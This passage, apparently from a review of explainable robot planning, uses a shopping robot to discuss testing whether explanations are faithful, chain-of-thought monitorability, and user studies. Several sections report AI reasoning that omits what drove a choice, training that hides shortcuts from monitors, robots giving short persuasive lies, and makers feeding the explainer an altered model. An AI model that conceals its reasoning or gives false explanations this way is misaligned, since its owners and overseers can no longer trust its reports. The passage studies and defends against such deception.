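| Set the weight of an unpaid item to 6.9, then 7.1 | The robot uses self-checkout at 6.9 and the queue at 7.1 |
| Ask the same question in two forms | Both answers give the same norms, ranking and alternative |
| Translate the answer back into logic | The translation is equivalent to the planner's result |
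| Plant a known bug in the planner | The explanation reveals it |

**Removing a norm.** On the original shopping trip, the robot says that it left the watch behind because the norm against stealing, T, ranks higher. Without T, it would bring home both items, so the explanation passes. In the shop with locked cases, removing T doesn't change what the robot does, so the explanation fails.

A good reason can also fail the check if another norm would have led to the same choice. Suppose the robot also has a top-priority norm against setting off the shop's alarm, and any theft would set it off. If the engineer removed only T, the robot would still not steal, although T was enough to rule out theft. The engineer should also try the reverse, keeping T and removing the alarm norm. If the choice stays the same but changes when both norms are removed, either norm was enough by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg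 describe a similar pair of measures for language software, one that removes the most important parts of the input and one that keeps only those parts.

At the checkout, the explanation gives the risk of an unpaid item as the reason for queueing and the risk of lateness as the downside. This explanation passes two checks. If the planner keeps only those two norms, queueing has a penalty of 1.0 and self-checkout 1.2, so the robot still queues. If the planner drops only the norm on unpaid items, queueing has a penalty of 1.3 and self-checkout 0.6, so the robot switches to self-checkout.

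The robot's claim that its choice changes at a weight of 7 can be tested by running the planner again at a weight just above 7 and another just below. At 7.1, the total for self-checkout is 1.31, just above the total for the queue, so the planner should choose the queue. At 6.9, the total for self-checkout is 1.29, just below the total for the queue, so the planner should choose self-checkout. In the variant where the robot can skip checking the screen, the planner would choose self-checkout at both weights, and the claim would fail the test. An approximate planner needs weights that are further apart, because if its totals can be off by 0.05, a difference of 0.01 doesn't show which option has the lower total.

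An engineer can check the explanations by asking the same question in two ways. "Why the glasses rather than the watch?" and "Why didn't you buy the watch instead of the glasses?" have the same foil, so both answers should report a tie. The engineer should compare the questions' formulas first, because similar questions such as "Why didn't you buy everything?" and "Why didn't you leave with everything?" can have different correct answers.

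A stricter version is to reverse the order of the actions so that the robot buys the watch, and then ask it why. If the robot said earlier that the glasses were more important and now says that the watch is, it is making up reasons to fit whatever it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses a similar check on language models, which sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with an argument for each.

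To check an explanation, a second translator that has not seen the original formula turns the robot's sentence back into logic, and a solver checks whether any case satisfies one formula but not the other. Suppose the errand is to leave the store with as many items as possible, and the robot says, "I must leave the store while holding everything." This sentence would fail the check because the two formulas differ on a trip where the robot brings home only the glasses. For a ranking, the translator should produce a comparison of priorities or weights, which ordinary code can check against the stored values. Using a language model as the translator is risky because it may translate the likely intended meaning of a mistaken sentence instead of its literal meaning.

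An engineer can test an explanation by planting a bug. Suppose the engineer secretly changes the chance that self-checkout misses an item from 10% to 1%. The cost of self-checkout falls to 0.7, so the robot goes there. A faithful explanation will mention the 1% risk, which anyone who knows the shop can question. If the robot says it was in a hurry, the explanation fails. The test can involve people without relying on their opinion of the explanation, because the engineer knows the fault and can count how often they find it. The bug has to be in something the explanation claims to describe, since an account of the robot's norms would not reveal a loose wheel.

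One popular test would reject correct explanations because it assumes that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the field's unstated assumptions. When the weight of an unpaid item falls from 10 to 7.5, for example, the shortest sufficient explanation for queueing correctly has to include another norm.

Two systems can make the same decisions on a single trip while reasoning differently, which contradicts another of those assumptions. A robot that ranks the norm against theft above everything else and a robot that gives that norm a weight of 5, at the same priority as the errands, will both bring home one item, but their explanations should differ. To tell them apart, an engineer could raise the weights of the glasses and the watch to 6. Only the second robot would then steal an item.

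### When the planner's choice was not the best

Many planners stop at a time limit and carry out the best plan they have found. Suppose the shopping robot stopped early and came home with nothing, for a penalty of 2. When the owner asks why it didn't buy the glasses, the planner runs again and finds that buying them would have carried a penalty of only 1. No norm favours what the robot did, but a program that treats every choice as optimal may generate a false explanation that includes such a norm.

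An honest answer is "Buying the glasses would have been better. My planner ran out of time before it found that plan." The second sentence should be checked against the search log, because the planner may instead have evaluated the purchase and miscalculated its cost. More computing time would fix a search that ended too early, but not a miscalculated cost.

If the new search is also approximate, it may miss a better plan, so the robot should say "I looked again and found no better plan." Some planners also calculate a lower bound, a cost that no plan can go below. If the robot's plan cost 2 and the lower bound is 1, the robot can truthfully say that any better plan would have lowered the cost by at most 1.

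The explanation should also account for errors in the estimates. The queue's total of 1.3 is better than self-checkout's 1.6, but if each total could be wrong by 0.2, the true order might be the reverse. The robot should therefore say "I estimated that the queue was better" rather than "The queue was better", because the planner compared only estimates.

### Planners that are language models

General-purpose language models can now control robots. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Google's model learned, by practicing in a simulation, to make a four-legged robot step on a bin's pedal and throw away soda cans. If such a model did the shopping, it might have no stored violation cost to compare with its explanation. It would usually have a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts.

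In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what drove its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the test is easy to repeat on a robot. An engineer could list the watch before the glasses in the instructions. If that switches the robot's choice to the watch, and its reasoning mentions only how useful watches are, the reasoning has left out the effect of the order.

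Such omissions seem to depend on how much computation the hint requires. Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and others on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but seldom did so when using the hint required computation. This suggests that a model could easily omit a preference for the first item on a list, but not as easily a long comparison of plans. The comparison at the checkout may be too short for this to apply, since a capable model can probably do the arithmetic without writing it down.

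A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If a robot writes that the shopkeeper isn't looking, its owner has a good reason to investigate. If it doesn't write this, that is much weaker evidence that it ignored the opportunity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between a model's written reasoning and the answer it then gives. An owner who hears only the answer could miss a reason that appears in the written reasoning.

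Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from the company's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

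The run was small and produced no released model, but a robot's designer could easily repeat the mistake. If training penalises reasoning that mentions theft, the robot may learn to omit theft from the text while still considering it. Rewarding explanations that owners like carries the same risk. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn more generally that new training methods, new data or larger models could make reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

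### Tests on robots

Robots add a difficulty that chatbots don't have, because the model may write a sensible scene description and reason, then choose its movement directly from the camera image. *ARC* (2026) points out that training can allow this, since a model can learn to produce the right text and the right movements separately.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study this problem in driverless cars and distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared a driving model's reasoning in 200 scenes before and after further training that rewarded better driving. The training often brought the car's path closer to an expert's even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In some of these cases, neither version's reasoning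 matched the scene. This counts against the idea that the car drives by following its written reasons, although the comparison was too small and its results too mixed to be conclusive.

Foutter and colleagues then describe two interventions that test the link more directly, one on the scene and one on the text. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road, researchers can remove the tree from the image, and the car should then drive straight on. They can also replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the car's reasoning, and the car should turn right. For the shopping robot, an engineer could edit "the machine misses one item in ten" to "one in a thousand". If the text determines the choice, the robot should switch to self-checkout.

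Editing every step of the reasoning during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, a second model that checks whether the steps are consistent. It compares the scene with the description, the description with the reason, the reason with the decision, and both the reason and the decision with the movement. Training a driving model to satisfy this critic made it 1.6 times as responsive to edited scenes as a leading model. They also prove that passing such checks is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient, because a model could generate perfectly consistent reasons and still compute the car's movements some other way.

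*Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts the reasoning short instead of editing it. The robot acts after writing none of its reasoning steps, then after one, two and so on. The researchers measure how much each action differs from the one it takes after all the steps. A large difference means the missing steps affected the action. The difference was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it was developed from a model that acted without reasoning. The difference was also generally smaller in a version that reasons and acts at the same time, so its text may describe an earlier state of the scene.

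This test measures whether the text affects the robot's action, but not whether the stated reason is the real one. A robot might act differently after a paragraph about theft only because the paragraph mentions the watch. Editing just the stated reason is more informative because the rest of the text stays the same.

*ARC* examines attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the model's next computation. After the robot was trained to write what it sees, what effect it intends and how its next action will produce that effect, the part of the model that generates movements attended substantially more to the text. That is encouraging, but Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as their example of a supposedly transparent mechanism that later studies called into question. An engineer should still edit the text and check whether the robot's actions change.

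Several tests for ordinary planners also work on language models, because they only require running the planner again. An engineer can remove a norm from the instructions, change a weight or reverse the question. Since a language model may choose differently each time, each version needs many runs. If the robot leaves the watch behind in 90 of 100 runs with the norm against theft and in 89 of 100 without it, the norm probably made little difference, even if the robot says it did.

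Checks on stored costs and search logs don't carry over to a language model planner unless the designer adds an ordinary program to make the final choice. The language model could propose several plans, and the program could calculate their violation costs and pick the lowest. An explanation of that comparison would be faithful in the same way as for any other planner. It would not show why the model proposed those plans, only that the chosen plan had the lowest violation cost of those compared.

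### False explanations that persuade

An explanation can also be deliberately false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati show in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that if model reconciliation is allowed to use corrections that contradict the robot's own model, the same search can produce false explanations that have all the other properties of good ones.

False explanations may even be shorter than true ones. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives the example of a rescuer who takes a roundabout route through a damaged building because rubble blocks the direct route in several places. A true explanation has to mention every pile of rubble, since one alone would not justify the detour, but a false explanation could justify it with a single invented obstacle.

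In the shop, the owner who believes that the robot had 120 euros and that the watch costs 15 needs two true corrections. The robot could replace both with one lie, "The watch cost 70 euros." The watch and glasses would then cost 130 euros together, so the owner would accept that the robot could not afford both. The lie satisfies the equation for a complete explanation, and people might well prefer it because it is shorter. But a program could detect it by comparing the stated price with the 50 euros in the robot's model.

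*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reserves the word "lie" for information that the robot knows to be false. It notes that the word could be stretched to cover any explanation reconstructed afterwards from a model the robot never used, or a minimal explanation that relies on the listener's other false beliefs. The narrower definition seems right, but the broader one identifies a real risk. The robot can honestly offer a comparison that it worked out after the trip if it says so, but presenting that comparison as what it was thinking during the trip would be misleading.

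*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives two examples of explanations that differ from the robot's actual reasoning. In the first, a robot solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the answer with a figure. In the second, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. According to the survey, the figure does little harm, but it leaves open whether people should tolerate the story about the cup. The figure gives a good reason to accept the answer even though the robot reached it another way, but the story gives no such reason and hides the breakage from the person most entitled to know about it.

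Explanations that agree with the robot's model can still deceive. A manufacturer could give the explaining software an altered copy of the model, in which the norm against theft ranks highest, while the planner uses one in which it doesn't. Every sentence of the explanation would then agree with the copy. Removing the norm and planning again would expose the deception, provided that the test uses the planner that actually runs the robot. An investigator would also need logs that neither the explaining software nor the manufacturer can rewrite. The robot could, for example, send a copy of its logs to an independent party at the end of each trip.

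## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can match the planner's computation exactly and still not help the robot's owner, who may misread it or find it too long to follow. Only experiments with people can show whether this happens, and their results depend on the participants' task.

### Understanding, prediction, trust and detection

Researchers have mostly used four measures:

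| Measure | What participants do | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated understanding | Rate statements such as "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | They may be confident and wrong |
| Prediction | Say what the robot would do in a new situation | They may guess correctly from what they would do themselves |
| Trust | Rate how much they trust the robot | The robot may not deserve it |
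| Detection | Judge whether the robot's plan fits a given set of priorities | They may work out the answer without understanding the robot |

Higher trust is a success only if the robot deserves it, and explaining the behaviour of a robot that steals should lower trust in it. Suppose researchers test two explanations on the owners of two kinds of shopping robot, one that never steals and one that steals whenever this gets more errands done. Half of the owners have each kind. After the first explanation, 80% of those whose robot never steals keep it, as do 75% of those whose robot steals. After the second, the figures are 70% and 10%. Overall, 77.5% of owners keep their robot after the first explanation and 40% after the second. The first explanation would therefore score higher in a study that measured overall trust, even though it barely helps people tell the robots apart.

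Most trust studies show participants only robots that behave well. Participants are right to trust these robots, but a flattering text with no information might produce just as much trust.

Trust ratings also depend on who is giving them. Winikoff found that people's trust in technology generally correlated with their trust in a pancake-making robot (0.52) and in a rescue drone (0.38). He measured trust with both a single question and a longer questionnaire, and excluded 27 of 131 people because their two scores differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

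### Ratings of understanding and trust

In the 2019 study by Kasenberg and colleagues, 89 people recruited online read five short conversations about the original ShopWorld trip. One group read the system's polished answers, a second read the same content translated literally from the logic, and a third read vague answers that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible." Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale after each conversation.

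| Statement | Variation explained by the type of answer | Polished against literal | Polished against vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | 28% | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | 12% | p = .004 | p = .060 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of answer had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05.)

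The polished answers got better ratings than the vague and literal ones on all three statements. The paper concludes that they beat both alternatives on trust, but their advantage in trust over the vague answers was not statistically significant. That comparison matters more, because the vague answers were readable and left out the norms. The literal answers were ungrammatical, so their lower ratings mainly show that people prefer proper English. The polished conversations also included follow-up questions that the published examples of vague answers lack, so some of the polished answers' advantage may come from extra detail.

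Participants never had to use what they had learned. Someone could strongly agree with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" while wrongly believing that ten missing items would justify a theft. The study therefore supports the wording of the answers, but it doesn't validate the algorithm Kasenberg and colleagues published in 2020 for finding the alternatives. The ratings might have been just as high if the algorithm had found the wrong alternative and the system had described it in equally good English.

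Winikoff included a group that got no explanation. Each participant read descriptions of six situations, three with the pancake robot and three with the drone, along with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, after removing those from inattentive or inconsistent participants.

People trusted the system more after reading contrastive explanations than after reading full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = .009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = .042). But neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff also asked whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less likely to think it had than people who read no explanation (p = .010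 and .012).

In one of these situations, the pancake flip, the full explanation added almost nothing to the description of the scene. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. In the other, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescue worker flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. An explanation might reasonably raise doubts here, since a reader could wonder whether the drone should have abandoned the worker.

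The full explanations also seem to misstate the drone's task in two situations, giving it as guiding a rescue worker when the drone is delivering supplies. The contrastive versions omit the task, so some of their advantage in trust for the drone may come from leaving out this error.

### Predicting what the robot will do

In a 2022 study of ethical principles, Krarup and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned to predict a robot's choice in a new case. They analysed answers from 245 people. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the trolley problem, based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Half of the versions covered only pulling the lever, and the other half were contrastive and also covered not pulling it.

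Participants then read about a man on a bridge who can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: that pushing is ethical, that not pushing is ethical, that both are, or that neither is.

The two cases make a good test because deontology and utilitarianism both permit pulling the lever, so anyone who remembered only the verdict would make the same prediction about pushing for either principle. But people must have used the reason, because those who had read that "pulling a lever is not inherently bad" thought the robot much less likely to approve of pushing than those who had read that saving five lives is better than saving one (p < .0001 with either wording).

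However, the deontological explanation doesn't list the actions the robot treats as inherently bad. Participants had to assume that these included pushing someone off a bridge, as they themselves would consider it inherently bad. If the designer had forgotten to list pushing, the robot would have permitted it, and the same assumption would have led participants to the wrong prediction.

The contrastive wording had no significant advantage. Krarup and colleagues highlight two differences that came close to significance, but only the first would favour contrastive wording, even if both were real. After the contrastive do-no-harm explanation, people were more inclined to expect the robot to permit refraining (p = .065), which is correct. After the contrastive deontological explanation, they were more inclined to expect it to forbid both options (p = .07), which is a mistake because they had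 read that doing nothing is not inherently bad.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, measured how well people could predict and describe a program's decisions. They had 124 students, none of them computer science majors, watch the program play a simple strategy game. At 14 points, the students predicted which of four objects the program would attack, then saw its choice. One group saw only this, while the others also saw bar charts of the rewards the program expected, broken down by type, maps of what had influenced those estimates, or both. At the end, all the students described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

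Students who had seen both displays wrote better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = .005). Seeing the reward bars, with or without the maps, also helped (p = .012). But predictions didn't improve over the session in any group. At three of the 14 points, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither the most accurate. At one of these, a student without explanations correctly reasoned that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while students with both displays tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

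A student can therefore give a good general account of a program and still fail to apply it. Predictions can also be too easy to show whether an explanation helps. At four other points, at least 75% of the students without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for improvement.

### Recognising a robot's priorities

An owner deciding whether to keep a robot needs to recognise its priorities, but may not need to predict every choice it makes. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on this. The researchers trained programs with different priorities to drive a simulated car or play Pac-Man, then asked people to identify each program's priorities. One driving program, for example, got a reward of 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes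 and 1 for speeding up.

The researchers varied whether participants saw reward bars, and whether they saw moments that came up often or moments where the program's choice mattered most. The reward bars helped more than the selection of moments did. Seeing the important moments also helped in Pac-Man, and combining them with reward bars was useful when a program's preferences differed only slightly.

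The study also shows that "priorities" can be ambiguous. A Pac-Man program with equal weights on every type of reward mostly went after ordinary pills, worth 1 point each, although eating a ghost earned at least 20, because there were far more pills. The researchers therefore decided the correct answers by watching the programs play several full games and examining their expected rewards. An owner who sees the shopping robot spend every trip buying things might similarly conclude that errands are its top priority, when the norm against theft outranks them all.

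Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants to detect when a delivery robot's priorities differed from their own. Each participant received a price for each of the robot's three concerns (travel time, collisions and intrusions), such as one dollar per second, and had to say whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different, randomly chosen priorities.

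The researchers recruited 106 people and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Of the 99 who remained, 49 saw each route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations comparing it with one to three alternatives. Each person judged three routes, which produced 297 answers.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. For a typical participant and question, the coefficients of the published model imply roughly these chances of a correct answer:

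| What participants saw | Robot with the participant's priorities | Robot with different priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Route and expected results | 68% | 44% |
| The same, with explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people judging a misaligned robot did slightly worse than chance. Their confidence still averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, about the same as when the robot shared their priorities. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 in both cases. The increase was partly justified, since people with explanations were right more often, but about a quarter of their answers about misaligned robots were still wrong.

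The task doesn't prove that participants understood why the robot chose its route. They could see the alternatives, so they could use a calculator to work out the cost of each one and reject the robot's route if another cost less. This may be good enough for an owner, because the explanation has supplied the better plan, but it would be less useful for predicting what the robot will do in another building.

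Finding a fault without being told to look for one is stronger evidence of understanding. The game-playing program in the study by Anderson and colleagues had learned to expect penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies. The researchers had not planted this error. Eight students pointed it out, all of whom had seen the reward bars. The bars therefore made the error visible, but most students who saw them missed it.

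### Doing better at a task

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people make a better plan. Participants had 15 minutes to choose activities for a family's afternoon. Each activity was worth points, but many activities conflicted. The planner and the explanation software had no access to the points, so participants had to use what they learned about the conflicts to decide what to give up. Of the 131 participants, 66 could question a language model in their own words, while the other 65 chose from fixed questions and got template answers.

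The language-model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did. But its average score was 20.8 out of 27, which was not significantly different from the template group's 20.5. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group got the maximum score.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this to mean that the interface helps those who engage with it. But more motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder in general. Researchers could test which explanation is right by randomly limiting how many questions each person may ask.

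Both groups had explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. An early trial by Eifler and Hoffmann compared planning with and without explanations of conflicts, but its six participants were all planning researchers who already knew the method. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a larger, later study for the claim that such explanations are better than none.

### Where the results agree and clash

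Explanations that reveal what a system values seem to help people recognise those values. This held for ethical principles, reward bars and comparisons of routes, in tasks with more or less definite answers. The evidence that explanations improve people's predictions is weaker. Predictions improved for a single principle that fits in one sentence, but not reliably for a game in which several considerations interacted.

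People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how it affects them. Fouilhé's participants found the language model more helpful but planned no better with it. In Winikoff's study, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in two situations, the same two in which the full explanation had made readers less sure that the system was right.

Three studies of contrastive explanations got different results, but they used the term for different things. In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, the explanations added alternative plans that participants would have struggled to find themselves, and they helped a great deal. In the one by Krarup and colleagues, they added a verdict on the other option, which many people could have worked out, and they made no significant difference. Winikoff's removed facts from a longer explanation, and they were better than full explanations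 but not better than giving no explanation. A contrast probably helps most when it contains something the listener doesn't know and can't easily infer.

This may also account for the disagreement over whether any explanation is better than none. It is obvious why a robot flips a pancake that is ready, so the explanations in Winikoff's study had little to add. In Sukkerd's study, half of the routes were wrong for the participant, and the explanations helped people identify them.

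### Robots, injured people and conflicting norms

All of these experiments used text, pictures or simulations. A physical robot might change the results, because an owner who unpacks a bag and finds no watch may be too annoyed to study a comparison of plans. The experiments were also short, whereas owners who live with a robot for months will see many of its choices. They may learn more from those choices than from the robot's explanations, or stop listening to the explanations.

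None of the participants had been injured or robbed. Experiments on blame have also asked people to judge a robot's justifications, but mostly as onlookers. A shopkeeper whose glasses have disappeared has different questions from an onlooker and more reason to doubt the answers. The researchers in Sukkerd's study also gave participants their priorities so that they could mark the answers. When a robot neglects something people actually care about, they may be quicker to notice, or more willing to explain it away.

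Few of the studies involved a conflict between norms. The pancake robot and the delivery robot made practical decisions. The trolley problem is a moral conflict, but the robot was judging what a man should do and had not broken a norm itself. In the study by Kasenberg and colleagues, the robot did break a norm, but the study measured only what people said about their understanding and trust.

A small experiment comes closer. In a bachelor's thesis, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, Wu (2024) had 40 students supervise a simulated robot as it searched a burning office building. Some decisions set one person's safety against another's, such as whether to send a firefighter in to rescue a badly injured victim. The robot made the less morally sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the student, who could also overrule it. All students saw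 how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity. Half also learned what would have made the robot choose differently.

The extra explanation raised trust in the robot's abilities from 5.38 to 5.82 on a seven-point scale (p = .029). Trust in its morality rose from 5.05 to 5.39, which was not significant (p = .55). Satisfaction with the explanations fell from 3.89 to 3.59 out of 5. Wu reports p = .97 for this change, apparently because Wu tested only for an increase. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about .06, so the fall should be tested again in a larger study.

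Students who got the extra explanation overruled the robot in 1.6% of cases, compared with 6% for the others (p = .092). Wu suggests they may have understood the robot better. They may equally have become complacent, and telling which would require a record of which decisions were wrong.

### A test with misaligned robots

A better experiment would combine prediction with detection, using robots that behave alike except when their different priorities lead to different choices. In the shopping example, one robot could rank T, the norm against theft, above its errands, while another gives T the same priority as the errands and a weight of 5. On the original trip, both buy the glasses and leave the watch.

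Each participant would play an owner who never accepts theft, and would read about this trip by one of the robots. The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups:

- The first group sees only a record of the trip.
- The second also reads the 2019 template's answer, that bringing both items "would have broken more important rules".
- The third instead reads an answer that matches the robot's ranking. The first robot's answer is "No number of missing items would justify a theft", and the second's is "I count one theft as five missing items."

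Participants would then predict what their robot would do on new errands, each for a single item. The researchers would tell them how important the item was compared with the glasses, and whether the robot had enough money.

| New errand | Robot that ranks T first | Robot that gives T a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An item it can afford | Buys it | Buys it |
| An item it can't afford, four times as important as the glasses | Leaves without it | Leaves without it |
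| An item it can't afford, six times as important as the glasses | Leaves without it | Steals it |

The first two errands are meant to identify people who have simply decided that their robot is a thief. Finally, participants would say whether they would keep the robot, how confident they were and how much they trusted it.

The template gives the same answer for both robots, so it can't help anyone tell them apart, though it might well raise trust in both. The matching answers would pass the test if they led more people to predict the theft by the second robot, without leading more people to predict one by the first. They should also widen the gap between the share of owners who keep the first robot and the share who keep the second. If people still keep the second robot, the researchers should check whether those people have at least become less confident.

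A fourth group could read an equally long text about the shop's opening hours, to check that the results don't come from length alone. The researchers should also vary the shops, items and weights, and include robots that misjudge something less serious than theft, such as how much the owner minds a delay. Some participants could play the shopkeeper, read the same explanations and decide whether to let the robot back in. If the explanations do well in this written test, the researchers could repeat it with a physical robot, real purchases and the participants' own shopping lists, in a shop whose owner has agreed to the thefts in advance.
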